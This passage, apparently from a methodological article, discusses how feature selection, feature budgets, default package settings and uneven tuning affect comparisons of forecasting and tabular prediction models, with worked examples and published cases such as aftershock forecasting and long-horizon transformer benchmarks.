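Economists often forecast from more than a hundred monthly indicators. A common method first compresses them into a few factors, weighted averages that capture as much of their shared movement as possible. Jushan Bai and Serena Ng (2008), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, dropped the indicators that did little to predict the target before computing the factors. This improved forecasts at every horizon they tested. The best indicators changed with the horizon and the period, and forecasting inflation one month ahead required especially strict selection.

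Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri were more sceptical of short lists in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* (2021). They used a statistical model that could be either sparse or dense, and estimated from the data how many predictors to include and how strongly to shrink their coefficients. On data from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance, they typically found support for a wide range of models, often with many predictors, rather than one small model. Researchers who use a method that always returns a short list can't detect this, and may conclude that the signal is sparse when they have only assumed it.

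In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues forecast US inflation from 1990 to 2015 with 122 variables. The best models didn't impose sparsity. A random forest was the most accurate at most horizons, with mean squared errors up to about 30% below those of simple benchmarks such as the random walk. Ridge regression beat the other linear machine learning methods, including the lasso, especially at short horizons. Bai and Ng's targeting improved the factor models only marginally.

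Medeiros and colleagues also restricted the random forest to variables that a version of the lasso had picked. This tests the feature list directly, because the learning method stays the same. The restricted forest was more accurate than the unrestricted one at one month ahead but less accurate at longer horizons.

These findings are compatible, partly because selection helps some methods more than others. The usual way of computing factors ignores the target, so it can give a large weight to an indicator that is useless for forecasting inflation, and dropping that indicator beforehand helps. Ridge regression and random forests already use the target to weight each variable, so selection helps them less. The results even agree at one month ahead, where Bai and Ng needed a very selective list and the restricted random forest did best.

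The other part of the explanation is that economic indicators tend to move together. Suppose each of 500 indicators equals the state of the economy plus its own independent noise, and both parts have a variance of 1. Inflation depends only on the state of the economy. If a forecaster averages k indicators, the noise in the average has a variance of 1/k, so the average explains 1/(1 + 1/k), or k/(k + 1), of the variance in the state of the economy.

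| Indicators used | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 50% | 83% | 91% | 98% | 99.8% |

A budget of 50 barely reduces forecast accuracy here, but the signal isn't sparse, since every indicator is equally useful and any other 50 would do as well. A lasso might select five indicators in one decade and a different five in the next, and both sets would forecast about equally well. So Bai and Ng can be right that a short list forecasts well, and Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri can also be right that the data don't identify one particular short list.

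### Evidence from general prediction

In the experiments in this section, researchers predict a property of separate items, such as tissue samples, rather than later values of a series. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about forecasting.

In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) compared 14 selection methods with random choice on 71 datasets, using five learning methods and five budgets for each dataset. For 500 features, their formula gives budgets of 3, 8, 23, 63 and 178. They scored each selection method by how much it reduced the error compared with random features. These scores differed by up to 15.8 percentage points between selection methods used with the same learning method, but by at most 5.4 points when the same selection method was used with different learning methods.

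Schäfer and colleagues found no evidence that matching the selection method to the learning method helps. The lasso's selections worked best with a linear model, but only by half a point. Features ranked by a random forest worked best with a pretrained neural network rather than another random forest. This is evidence against the idea that a feature list made for one model seriously disadvantages others. The scores are averages over all the datasets and budgets, though, so the problem could still occur for a particular dataset or k.

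Wrappers, which Kohavi and John recommend, did badly, partly because each selection was limited to one hour. One wrapper ran out of time in up to 47% of its runs and then kept features at random.

Random choice is also a useful baseline for feature selection methods. *Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues, 2027) used it to test eight unsupervised methods, which pick features without using the target. It compared them with 100 random draws of features on 23 datasets, mostly images and gene measurements, with between 325 and 22,283 features. None of the methods was significantly better than random choice with any of five classifiers, and a few were significantly worse in some of the tests. Across all the datasets and measures, including tests that grouped similar items, a method scored more than two standard deviations below the random average in 34% of cases and more than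 two above it in 21%.

On the image data, some methods probably did badly because they picked many neighbouring pixels, which are nearly identical, while random choice spread its picks over the whole picture. Random choice had its lowest classification scores on madelon, an artificial dataset with a few relevant features among 500, and two of the simpler selection methods clearly beat it there. This is to be expected, because a random sample will probably miss most of the relevant features when there are so few.

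Supervised selection can do much better than random choice, as the ozone results show. A paper that gives its baselines 50 features could therefore also report results for the same baselines with 50 randomly chosen features. If the errors are similar, the feature ranking has contributed little.

Eckhart, Lenhof and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive benchmarking of machine learning algorithms and dimensionality reduction methods*, measured how smaller feature budgets affect prediction error. They predicted how sensitive cancer cells are to 179 drugs from the activity of more than 17,000 genes, with at least 600 cell samples per drug. They tried every number of features k from 1 to 25 and then values up to 500, and chose the features using only the training data. Most drugs had their lowest error with around 300 features. Compared with the best model at k = 300, the squared error rose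 by more than 10% in only 3% of cases when k was cut to 100, and in 27% when it was cut to 15.

The best way to reduce the number of inputs also depended on k and on the learning method. With principal components, the weighted averages that economists use as factors, the average error rose as k increased beyond 200, but only because of the two tree-based methods. With the elastic net, a linear regression that combines the ridge and lasso penalties, more than 200 components worked better than any other choice of inputs.

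### Equal budgets, unequal coverage: the TabOmics case

Models with the same nominal budget can receive very different shares of the features. *TabOmics* (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small pretrained neural network for tables with thousands of columns and compared it with other methods on 46 classification tasks, 35 of them from two collections of cancer data. The main measure was AUROC, which for two classes is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

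The closest rival was TabPFN-3.5, a pretrained network with about 30 times as many parameters. Both can run the data through the network several times, with some changes each time, and average the predictions. The researchers gave every pretrained network the same number of these runs (called forward passes), either one or eight.

In each pass, TabOmics reads all the features left after basic cleaning, while TabPFN-3.5 reads at most 768. Eight passes of TabPFN-3.5 therefore cover at most about 6,000 features, and 29 of the 46 tasks had more than that after cleaning. The widest table had 57,133 features, so TabPFN-3.5 could read only about a tenth of them.

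| Model | Passes | Mean AUROC | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics | 8 | 0.943 | 65.2 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 8 | 0.942 | 3.1 |
| TabOmics | 1 | 0.941 | 15.5 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1 | 0.929 | 2.5 |

With eight passes each, TabOmics scored higher on 32 tasks and TabPFN-3.5 on 14. TabOmics won 26 to 9 on the two cancer collections but only 6 to 5 on the third.

TabPFN-3.5's package recommends using enough passes to cover every feature, which would take more than 50 on the widest tables. López-García and colleagues kept the number of passes equal to control the comparison, and they say that the results don't show how well TabPFN-3.5 could do with full coverage. The 32 wins therefore support the claim that TabOmics is more accurate when both models use eight passes, but not that it is more accurate when each model is at its best.

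The two models also used different amounts of computing time for the same number of passes. TabPFN-3.5 took at most 16 seconds for eight passes on any task, while TabOmics took up to 1,506 seconds. At two seconds per pass, TabPFN-3.5 would need about 150 seconds for the 75 passes required to cover all 57,133 features. With an equal time limit, it probably could have processed every feature on every task.

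These results don't show whether full coverage would have reversed the ranking. TabPFN-3.5's AUROC rose by 0.013 between one pass and eight, when it saw more features. But another network, TabPFN-Wide, gained 0.010 even though it already read every feature in a single pass, so much of TabPFN-3.5's improvement may have come from averaging. Counting the wins separately for the 17 tasks that TabPFN-3.5 covered fully and the 29 that it didn't would be a useful check, and the researchers have published the detailed results needed to do it.

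### How to read a curve of error against k

A graph of test error against the number of features, k, with one line for each method, shows how much a result depends on the feature budget. The same paper has enough data for such a graph. López-García and colleagues ranked genes in several ways and gave the top k to the same logistic regression on eight tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC, where higher is better, so the curves are inverted compared with error curves. The F-test ranks each gene separately by how much its average activity differs between the classes.

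| Ranking method | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics | 0.926 | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.962 |
| Random forest | 0.920 | 0.949 | 0.953 | 0.959 |
| F-test | 0.897 | 0.927 | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Random choice | 0.782 | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.945 |

With all the genes, the same logistic regression scored 0.953.

The slope of the error curve at the reported k is the most important thing to check. If the error is still falling steeply there, more features would probably improve the model. If it is rising, the extra features are making the model worse. Every curve in the table improves quickly between 10 and 50 genes. After that, the TabOmics ranking gains little, while random choice is still improving at 500.

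Results that barely change over the tested range of k may still change outside it. The ozone forecasts barely changed between 24 and 36 features, but using all 1,700 or more raised the errors of the tree methods and gave the lasso its best rank. The best k can also depend on what the forecast is for. When Marvin and colleagues trained their models to give more weight to days with dangerous ozone levels, using more than 30 features improved forecasts of those days, so they raised k to 100.

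Which ranking method is better can depend on the number of features kept (k). At k = 50, the F-test ranking is 0.022 behind the random forest ranking, but at k = 500 it is 0.002 ahead. The F-test may fill short lists with near-duplicate genes, which matters less in a long list. A lead of 0.002 on eight tasks is too small to show that the F-test is better at k = 500. But someone who saw only the k = 50 results would wrongly conclude that it is a poor way to choose genes in general.

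The paper in the invented example reports each model's error at only one value of k, and that value differs between models. Suppose the full results for its random forest and its new model were as follows, with errors scaled so that the random forest's error at k = 50 is 100.

| Model | k = 50 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 85 |
| New model | 95 | 88 |

The paper reports an error of 88 for the new model and 100 for the random forest, a 12% reduction. The gap shrinks to 5% when both models use 50 features, and when both use 500, the random forest's error is about 3% lower.

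If the curves cross, a ranking at k = 50 is valid only for people who must use about 50 features, perhaps because each one requires a costly measurement. Anyone without that limit should compare the models with each at its own best k, chosen on validation data. The crossing point can also move with the amount of training data, as the break-even point did in the ridge regression example.

Some crossings are only noise. Near the point where two curves meet, the difference between the methods is small, and another test period could easily reverse it. At every k, researchers can calculate the difference in error on each test case, then the mean difference and its standard error. The crossing is convincing only if each method is clearly ahead on one side of it. In forecasting, the standard errors have to allow for correlation between neighbouring dates and regions, or a chance crossing can look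 real.

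## Are default package settings a neutral choice?

A package's developers choose its default settings for their own reasons, so giving every baseline its defaults isn't neutral just because the researchers who ran the comparison didn't pick the numbers. A default may suit the data the developers had in mind, keep the running time short, or stay at an old value so that users' existing code gives the same results. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, say that packages often set their defaults ad hoc.

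Defaults also change between versions. Random forests in scikit-learn had 10 trees by default until version 0.22 (2019), and have had 100 since. If a paper reports "a random forest with default settings" but not the version, readers can't tell whether it used 10 trees or 100.

Some papers use the word "default" for settings that the researchers fixed themselves. *WhatIf-Bench* describes its plain regression baselines as having default settings, but its XGBoost model has a learning rate of 0.05, and the package's own default is 0.3. (The learning rate is how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones.)

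### One method, several packages

Each split in a random forest's trees considers only a random subset of the features. For regression, which covers most forecasting, three popular packages each use a different default size for that subset.

| Package | Features considered at each split | With 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| randomForest (R) | A third | 16 |
| ranger (R) | The square root | 7 |
| scikit-learn (Python) | All | 50 |

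If each tree's error has variance v and the errors of any two trees have correlation r, the average of B trees has an error variance of rv + (1 − r)v/B. With hundreds of trees, this is close to rv. Considering fewer features at each split makes the trees less alike, which lowers r, but it also makes each tree worse, which raises v. If only one of the 50 features is useful, it is a candidate at 14% of splits in ranger and at every split in scikit-learn. If many features are useful, the more varied trees may predict better, so none of the three defaults is right for every dataset.

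macroforecast's *Replicating Goulet Coulombe et al. (2021)* documents an attempt to reproduce one package's results with another. The original paper forecast ten monthly US economic series with random forests and other models in R, and the replication used scikit-learn. The forest in the replicators' own package would have considered all the features by default, so they set the share to one third by hand to match the original. One month ahead, the forests' errors relative to the benchmark then came within about 0.02 of the published ones. At 24 months the average difference was about 0.16.

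The notes probably go too far in attributing most of the remaining gap to differences between the two packages' forests. A plain autoregression, which contains no forest, was also off by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.092 for all the models that covered the full test period. The replicators also found a default in their scoring function that nobody had thought of as a setting. One model needed a data series that starts in 1992, so the function cut every model's test period from 1980–2017 to 1992–2017 without a warning.

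Packages also differ in their defaults for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes/no outcome. R's standard function fits the model without a penalty, while scikit-learn adds a ridge penalty unless the user turns it off. Suppose a feature is +1 in ten past cases, nine of which were "yes", and −1 in ten others, nine of which were "no". For a new case with +1, R predicts a 90% chance of "yes" and scikit-learn predicts 82%. If the feature is recorded in units ten times as large, so that its values are 0.1 and −0.1, R's forecast stays at 90% but scikit-learn's falls to 52%. With 2,000 cases instead of 20, and the feature in its original units, the two forecasts would differ by only about 0.1 percentage points.

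A default penalty can also be far too small. Scikit-learn's ridge regression uses a default penalty of 1, but the best penalty is 500 in the earlier worked example with 600 observations and 500 features. The table gives the expected squared errors when the features have a variance of 1. Always forecasting the average has an expected squared error of 1.

| Features | Default penalty | Best penalty |
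|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| 50, including all 20 that matter | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 50, signal spread equally | 1.04 | 0.98 |

The default ridge regression does far worse than forecasting the average when it uses all 500 features, but the default penalty reduces its accuracy very little when it uses 50. In the invented example, the short list of features may therefore have limited the harm from the default penalty, and a critic who asked only for all 500 features would have made that baseline worse.

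### Fixed defaults and automatic selection

A penalty of 1 is the same default for every dataset. Other packages select their settings from the data, so a user who sets nothing still gets a model tuned to the series. The best-known case in forecasting is auto-ARIMA. An ARIMA model forecasts from a certain number of past values and past errors. Auto-ARIMA tries different numbers of each and keeps the combination that scores best on an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra coefficient.

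Readers of a paper that lists "ARIMA (default)" can easily miss whether the model's settings were fixed or chosen automatically. In the Python package statsmodels, an ARIMA model with default settings uses neither past values nor past errors as predictors, so it forecasts the average of the series. Auto-ARIMA, which chooses these settings from the data, might be a strong baseline on the same series.

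Automatic model selection also depends on default settings. Two Python versions of auto-ARIMA, in pmdarima and statsforecast, set the season length to 1 unless the user changes it, so by default they do not try seasonal models with a yearly cycle on monthly sales. R's version takes the season length from the data if the user has stored the series with its frequency. Anyone who reports auto-ARIMA as a baseline for seasonal data should therefore state the season length.

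The rule for choosing how many past values an autoregression uses also matters. In the macroforecast replication, two parts of the software used different rules for the same autoregression. In one case, an information criterion applied to all the training data picked one past value, while a validation split picked four, partly because the split held back the most recent years. The forecast errors differed by only about 1%, so the choice made little difference here.

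A paper could truthfully call a baseline tuned even if the search range left out every good setting. For example, scikit-learn's self-tuning ridge regression tries only penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10 by default. In the worked example with 500 features, 10 is the best of the three, but its expected squared error is 1.81, well above the 1 for forecasting the average.

### How much tuning gains

Probst and colleagues define a method's tunability on a dataset as the difference between its error with a reference setting and with the best possible setting. Averaging this difference over datasets gives one figure per method.

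They measured it for six methods on 38 yes/no classification tasks, using AUROC as the score (higher is better). For most methods they had about 500,000 test runs with random settings. For each method and dataset, they trained a second model on these runs to predict any setting's score. They then searched 100,000 random settings for the one with the best predicted score on each dataset, and for the one with the best average predicted score over all the datasets, which they call the optimal default.

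| Method | Gain from tuning over package defaults | Share of the gain that better fixed defaults would give |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.069 | 46% |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 | 14% |
| XGBoost | 0.043 | 60% |
| Decision tree | 0.038 | 58% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.031 | 81% |
| Random forest | 0.010 | 30% |

The last column shows which methods have poor defaults and which need tuning for each dataset. For nearest neighbours, the problem is mostly the default. The package used 7 neighbours, while the best fixed number was 30, the highest the researchers tried. XGBoost gets over half of its improvement from one better set of fixed settings, with a learning rate of 0.018 instead of 0.3 and about 4,200 trees instead of 500. For support vector machines, no fixed setting is much better than the default, so they have to be tuned for each dataset. To estimate these shares fairly, Probst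 and colleagues chose the better defaults on nine tenths of the datasets and tested them on the rest.

These gains are what a near-perfect search would find, and a user with 50 tries would get less. The gains also vary a lot between datasets. The elastic net gained 0.5 on one dataset, which alone adds 0.013 to its average over 38 datasets.

Using default settings for every method therefore favours methods that need little tuning. If tuning brought these average gains, a random forest that beats XGBoost by 0.02 with default settings would lose by 0.013 after tuning. Researchers who compared only the defaults would report the wrong winner for anyone who tunes, even though they treated both methods identically.

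*To tune or not to tune?* (2021) repeated the exercise with 500 settings on each of 200 datasets. Support vector machines, gradient boosting (the family that includes XGBoost) and Extra Trees were the most tunable, and decision trees and random forests the least. The random forest result agrees with Probst and colleagues, but the decision tree result agrees less well. This may be partly because the later paper measures tunability by the standard deviation of the gains across datasets. By that measure, a method that gained 0.05 from tuning on every dataset would have a tunability of zero.

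Both studies cover classification. For forecasting, the ranking of methods may carry over, but the size of the gains may not.

### Tuning only the new model

Researchers more often tune their own model and leave competing models at their default settings, as de Lacy and colleagues did in the depression study. TabArena, a benchmark for prediction from tabular data, has results for the same methods with and without tuning, so we can use it to estimate how uneven tuning affects a comparison.

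In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran each tunable method with its default setting and with 200 random settings. They chose among the settings by cross-validation, using only the training data. In a third version, they took a weighted average of the predictions from several settings instead of keeping only the best one.

The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win ten comparisons for every one it loses, and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points. The ratings below cover the 38 classification datasets in the benchmark at launch and come from files that one of its creators posted on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site (LennartPurucker, in *New LBs*). CatBoost is a tree-based method, like a random forest, and TabM and RealMLP are neural networks.

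| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1,454 | 1,469 | 1,479 |
| TabM | 1,375 | 1,487 | 1,574 |
| XGBoost | 1,253 | 1,412 | 1,452 |
| RealMLP | 1,253 | 1,357 | 1,552 |
| LightGBM | 1,198 | 1,463 | 1,537 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,159 | 1,214 |
| Extra Trees | 915 | 1,196 | 1,252 |

If researchers tune both LightGBM and XGBoost, LightGBM should win 57% of the time. If they tune only one and leave the other at its default settings, the tuned one should win 77% of the time, whichever it is. Researchers who favored either method could therefore make it look better by tuning only that method, without reporting any false numbers.

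Even when all models are treated the same way, their ranking depends on whether they are run at default settings, tuned or averaged. At default settings, CatBoost is expected to beat LightGBM 81% of the time. After tuning, the two are evenly matched, and with averaging, LightGBM is expected to win 58% of the time. Averaging matters most for the neural networks. Over the whole benchmark, TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP were the top three with averaging, but Erickson and colleagues report that all three would have ranked below CatBoost without it.

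Even TabArena doesn't treat the methods exactly alike. The developers of the neural networks chose the search ranges for their own models' settings, while the ranges for LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost came from earlier work and from the benchmark team. TabArena's defaults are also better than what a user gets from the bare package, because most of them are averages of eight models trained on different parts of the data.

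The strongest baseline at default settings may not be the strongest after tuning. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) compared six trained baselines at all three levels on data from exact formulas. TabM was the best tuned baseline overall, but RealMLP was the best at default settings on the smallest training sets. Researchers who run every baseline at default settings and tune only the best one could therefore miss the baseline that would be strongest after tuning.

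### The best of many tries

Tuning improves a model, and it also raises the model's measured score by luck. If researchers choose the settings by their test scores, the improvement they report includes both effects.

Suppose a model has many settings, all with a true error of 100. The test set is finite, so each measured error differs from 100 by random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the lowest measured error researchers should expect if the noise is independent and follows a bell curve.

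| Settings tried | Lowest error on the test data | The same setting on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 96.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 95.0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 93.5 | 100 |

A rival that the researchers ran once scores 100 on average, so the best of 100 tries with an equally good model appears to beat it by 5%. On a short test period the noise could easily be 5 instead of 2, and the best of 100 tries would then appear 12.5% better, slightly more than the whole win in the invented example.

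In practice, some settings are better than others. If their true errors also vary with a standard deviation of 2, the best of 20 will score 94.7 on the test data and 97.4 on new data, so half of the apparent gain is real. Choosing on separate validation data keeps the real half and removes the rest, because the test data play no part in the choice. The noise in real experiments is also partly shared, since a difficult month raises the error for every setting, and only the noise that differs between settings can produce a false winner.

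Rerunning one setting with different random starting points, or trying many models, has the same effect if researchers report the best result. In *Multi-Objective Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Borchert, Salinas and colleagues (2022) report that the best deep learning model beat every classical one on 40 of 44 datasets. They had trained five deep learning methods at nine settings each and a sixth at three, for a total of 48 candidates against seven classical methods. If "best" means the best of all 48, some of the 40 wins may come from the extra tries. However, two of the networks also had clearly better average ranks than any classical method.

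### A benchmark that tuned its baselines afterwards

*WhatIf-Bench* is a useful case because it checked how much its weak baselines mattered. The benchmark has 37,665 tasks built on simulations of data centres, power grids, traffic and water networks. A forecaster receives the past values of a target and of the inputs that drive it, such as a pump setting, plus the inputs' future values. In "replay" tasks the future inputs repeat a past event, while in "novel" tasks they go beyond anything in the history.

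The plain baselines are linear regression, ridge regression and XGBoost, which predict each value only from the inputs at the same moment. In an appendix, the researchers tried 34 variants of these models. They changed how they built the training examples, which versions of the inputs the models received, and how many past values of the target the models could use. They didn't tune XGBoost's usual hyperparameters, such as tree depth. The table gives the skill of the plain version and the best variant relative to a no-change forecast.

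| Model | All tasks | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 26.2% → 32.9% | 49.0% → 54.8% | −6.7% → 0.2% |
| Ridge regression | 25.4% → 32.7% | 47.5% → 54.5% | −6.1% → 0.7% |
| XGBoost | 42.9% → 51.6% | 65.0% → 72.2% | 6.7% → 15.8% |

The gains came mainly from information about the target's recent values. The new way of building training examples didn't help without it, and adding a single past value improved XGBoost by about 3 points. So most of what the paper calls tuning was a change of features, which added the information a standard model can lose to a no-change forecast for lacking.

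The researchers chose the best variants by their test scores because each task has only its own history and no separate validation set. They could instead have chosen the variants on three of the simulators and tested them on the fourth. Choosing by test score probably inflated XGBoost's gain only slightly, since the five richest variants all scored between 50.4% and 51.6%, and any of them would have given most of the gain. The effect is less certain for linear regression, whose best variant gained nearly 7 points, while three variants with more features gained only about 3.

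The paper's main conclusions hold after tuning. Every model still does much worse on novel tasks, and the best pretrained time-series model (64.5%) and the best language model (72.5%) remain well ahead. Tuning did change the middle of the ranking. Plain XGBoost scored below all seven pretrained numerical models, while the best variant scored above three of them, two by less than a point. On novel tasks, the best variant was still behind all seven, and more tuning might not help much there, because a standard tree model can't follow a trend beyond the values in its training data.

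### Weak statistical baselines in foundation-model papers

In a 2024 *Foresight* article, *LLMs and Foundational Models: Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped*, Christoph Bergmeir checked the published results for time series foundation models and found that performance was often far below what the papers claimed. The statistical baselines were often poorly implemented, selectively chosen or missing.

Hyndman (2026) repeated the criticism in August 2026 in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, which answers a journalist's questions. Hyndman calls poor implementation of the statistical baselines the biggest problem that Bergmeir identified, and says papers routinely compare their models with "under-tuned or de-ensembled versions of classical methods". An ensemble is an average of several forecasts, and a de-ensembled baseline is just one of those forecasts, even though the method's reputation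 came from the full average. Hyndman would ask exactly what the baselines were, how the researchers tuned them, and whether they had the same averaging and cross-validation as in the studies that established their reputation.

A method loses a large advantage when its forecasts are not averaged. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.6, their average has a 20% lower squared error than either one. In the study by Borchert and colleagues, averaging the nine versions of a simple neural network improved its mean rank from 12.3 to 9.5, ahead of a single copy of DeepAR, a more complex network with a mean rank of 9.9. That comparison alone would have made the simple network look like the better design, but averaging nine copies of DeepAR gave a mean rank of 6.7.

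Hyndman's reply contains no new experiment, and he co-wrote R's auto-ARIMA software, so he isn't a neutral party either. Bergmeir's findings are from 2024, and newer foundation models are stronger, but the complaint is about how researchers run the comparison, which a better model doesn't fix. Researchers have since rerun some published comparisons with stronger baselines, and those reruns are better evidence of how often a weak baseline determined the result.

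### When defaults are the right choice

Many users never change a setting, so the default column is the relevant one for them. It shows that CatBoost is a much better choice than LightGBM without tuning, which can't be seen from the tuned columns.

Tuning also takes much longer than using default settings. On TabArena's classification datasets, tuning LightGBM took about 380 seconds per thousand rows, compared with two seconds at default settings. Tuning and averaging raised CatBoost's rating by only 25 points, for about 240 times the training time. In a rolling-origin forecasting evaluation with 47 monthly cutoffs, trying 200 settings at each cutoff means 9,400 fits per model, before any cross-validation.

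Defaults can also be chosen for speed, and the best default depends on how long the user can wait for a forecast. Borchert and colleagues used their results to learn good default models for new datasets under different time limits. The average rank of their recommended combinations improved from 13.8 with a limit of 1 millisecond per forecast to 5.6 with 100 milliseconds and 4.4 with no limit.

Using defaults also limits how far researchers who propose a new model can weaken a rival, because they didn't choose the rival's settings. But they can still choose the package and the version, and with random forests that choice alone changes how many features each split considers. They also write the defaults of their own model, often after testing it on the same public datasets that appear in the comparison, and defaults chosen this way are already tuned. When Probst and colleagues chose improved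 defaults for the elastic net, the improvement was 0.045 on the datasets they had used to choose the new values and 0.032 on datasets they had held back.

Default settings can also be enough when the baseline wins. In the depression study, the untuned baselines were slightly more accurate than the tuned network, and tuning them would be more likely to widen that lead than to reverse it. If a baseline loses with default settings, however, the result shows little about how well the baseline method can perform.

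Default settings seem most natural in a comparison with a pretrained model that forecasts without further training, since neither model is then adjusted to the data. This comparison is fair for a user who wants a forecast in a few seconds. For other users, the pretrained model must also be compared with tuned models, and on tabular data it often still wins. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the TabArena ratings of June 2026, in which the pretrained model TabPFN-3 has 1,673 points at its default settings and LightGBM has 1,433 after tuning and averaging. TabPFN-3 should therefore win about 80% of comparisons between the two. It also needs only 5 seconds of training time per thousand rows, compared with 417 for LightGBM, though only TabPFN-3 runs on a graphics processor.

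That result doesn't cover all kinds of data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three untuned pretrained models with traditional models on 142 datasets. It tested the traditional models both at default settings and after tuning and averaging. The pretrained models did better on small datasets and stayed competitive on data split by time, up to 100,000 rows. The traditional models did better on larger datasets and on grouped data, where the test cases come from groups, such as hospitals, that don't appear in the training data.

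"Without tuning" also describes only what the user does. The developers of a pretrained model have usually tried many designs, and its training data may include the test series, whereas an auto-ARIMA baseline is fitted only to the history of the series it forecasts. Hyndman cites a 2025 study of 401 datasets used across 22 time series foundation models, which found that only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models.

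## What happened when published wins were tested against stronger baselines?

### Earthquake aftershocks

In 2018, DeVries and colleagues published a neural network in Nature that forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. It estimated the chance of an aftershock in each small cell of ground from 12 inputs: the absolute values of six components of the stress change, and the same six values with minus signs. Its AUROC was 0.85, where chance would give 0.5. The baseline scored 0.58 using Coulomb stress, the classical measure of how far an earthquake pushes nearby faults towards slipping. Nature's news site reported that artificial intelligence "nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

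Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, kept the data and the test but changed the baseline to a logistic regression fitted to a single input, the sum of the absolute stress components.

| Model | Fitted parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress | – | 0.58 |
| Deep network | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
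| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The last model uses only the distance from the rupture and the fault's average slip, without any measure of stress. With one metre of slip, its score reaches 50% about 24 km from the rupture, and with ten metres, about 77 km. Only 5.4% of the cells that scored above 50% had aftershocks, so these scores are not real-world probabilities. The deep network's figure was also 5.4%.

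The stronger baseline had already been published in 2017, when largely the same team reported an AUROC of about 0.85 for several simple stress measures. Their 2018 paper said that such measures explained most of the network's result. Mignan and Broccardo reproduced the published numbers and disputed only the conclusion that deep learning had improved the forecast. Comparing the network with the team's own 2017 results would have shown no improvement.

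### Transformers at long horizons

A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, learns how strongly each part of its input should influence every other part. Around 2020, researchers began adapting transformers to forecast hundreds of steps ahead and reported large gains over older methods. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that every non-transformer baseline in these papers forecast one step at a time, using each forecast as an input for the next, while most of the transformers forecast all the steps at once.

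Forecasting one step at a time lets small errors build up. Suppose a series keeps 90% of its distance from the average at each step, but a model estimates 95%. The error barely matters one step ahead. After 20 steps, its forecast keeps 36% of the distance instead of the correct 12%. A model fitted to values 20 steps apart would estimate the 12% directly.

Zeng and colleagues therefore built a baseline that forecasts every step directly and is otherwise as simple as possible. Each future value is a weighted sum of past values. One version, DLinear, first separates the trend from the rest of the series. The table compares DLinear's mean squared errors 96 steps ahead with those of FEDformer, the best of the five transformers they tested.

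| Data | FEDformer | DLinear | No-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.193 | 0.140 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.587 | 0.410 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.148 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The linear models had 20% to 50% less error than FEDformer in most cases. The errors were nearly equal (0.375 and 0.376) on one dataset of hourly readings from power-grid equipment. On exchange rates, the no-change forecast beat all five transformers. Most of the transformers also did not improve when given a longer history, which suggests that they weren't making much use of the order of events.

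Newer transformers then regained the lead. The best known, PatchTST, which cuts each series into short segments, beat DLinear in most comparisons. In *Unlocking the Power of Patch*, Tang and Zhang attribute the success of such models largely to the segments and remain sceptical of transformers for forecasting.

Some of DLinear's later losses also came from an attempt to make comparisons fair. A 2023 paper gave every model the same 96 past values, although DLinear's creators had already reported that it needs at least 336 to fit well. On the weather data, this raised DLinear's error from 0.176 to 0.196, and several later papers reported about 0.196. According to *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025), most methods in this field are still compared using 96 past values.

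### Five winners, retested with equal tuning

By 2024, five models led the most popular benchmark for long-horizon forecasting, and most had won a large majority of the comparisons in their own papers. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, retested all five on 14 datasets. They gave each model 40 tuning trials per search and tuned the length of the history along with other settings. They chose the settings on validation data, then trained each final model from three random starting points.

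| Model | Comparisons won in its own paper | Average rank in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear (2022) | 50% | 3.21 |
| PatchTST (2023) | 88% | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer (2024) | 81% to 94% | 3.00 |
| iTransformer (2024) | 33% to 71% | 2.93 |
| TimeXer (2024) | 86% | 2.93 |

Both columns use squared error. TimeMixer's lower figure was obtained after tuning, and iTransformer's higher figure after its paper averaged the four horizons and merged four similar datasets into one.

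If the five models were equally good, each would have an average rank of 3. Brigato and colleagues added a sixth model of their own and tested whether the ranks differed by more than chance. The p-value was 0.95, so equally good models would produce differences at least this large 95% of the time.

The choice of datasets and horizons can also easily make one of these models look like the winner. iTransformer's average error was 20% below the next best, but nearly all of that lead came from one dataset of brain signals. Without that dataset, the average errors of iTransformer, TimeXer, PatchTST and DLinear ranged only from 0.48 to 0.51. On a subset of six datasets, the winner was TimeXer, DLinear or iTransformer, depending on which of the four horizons was left out.

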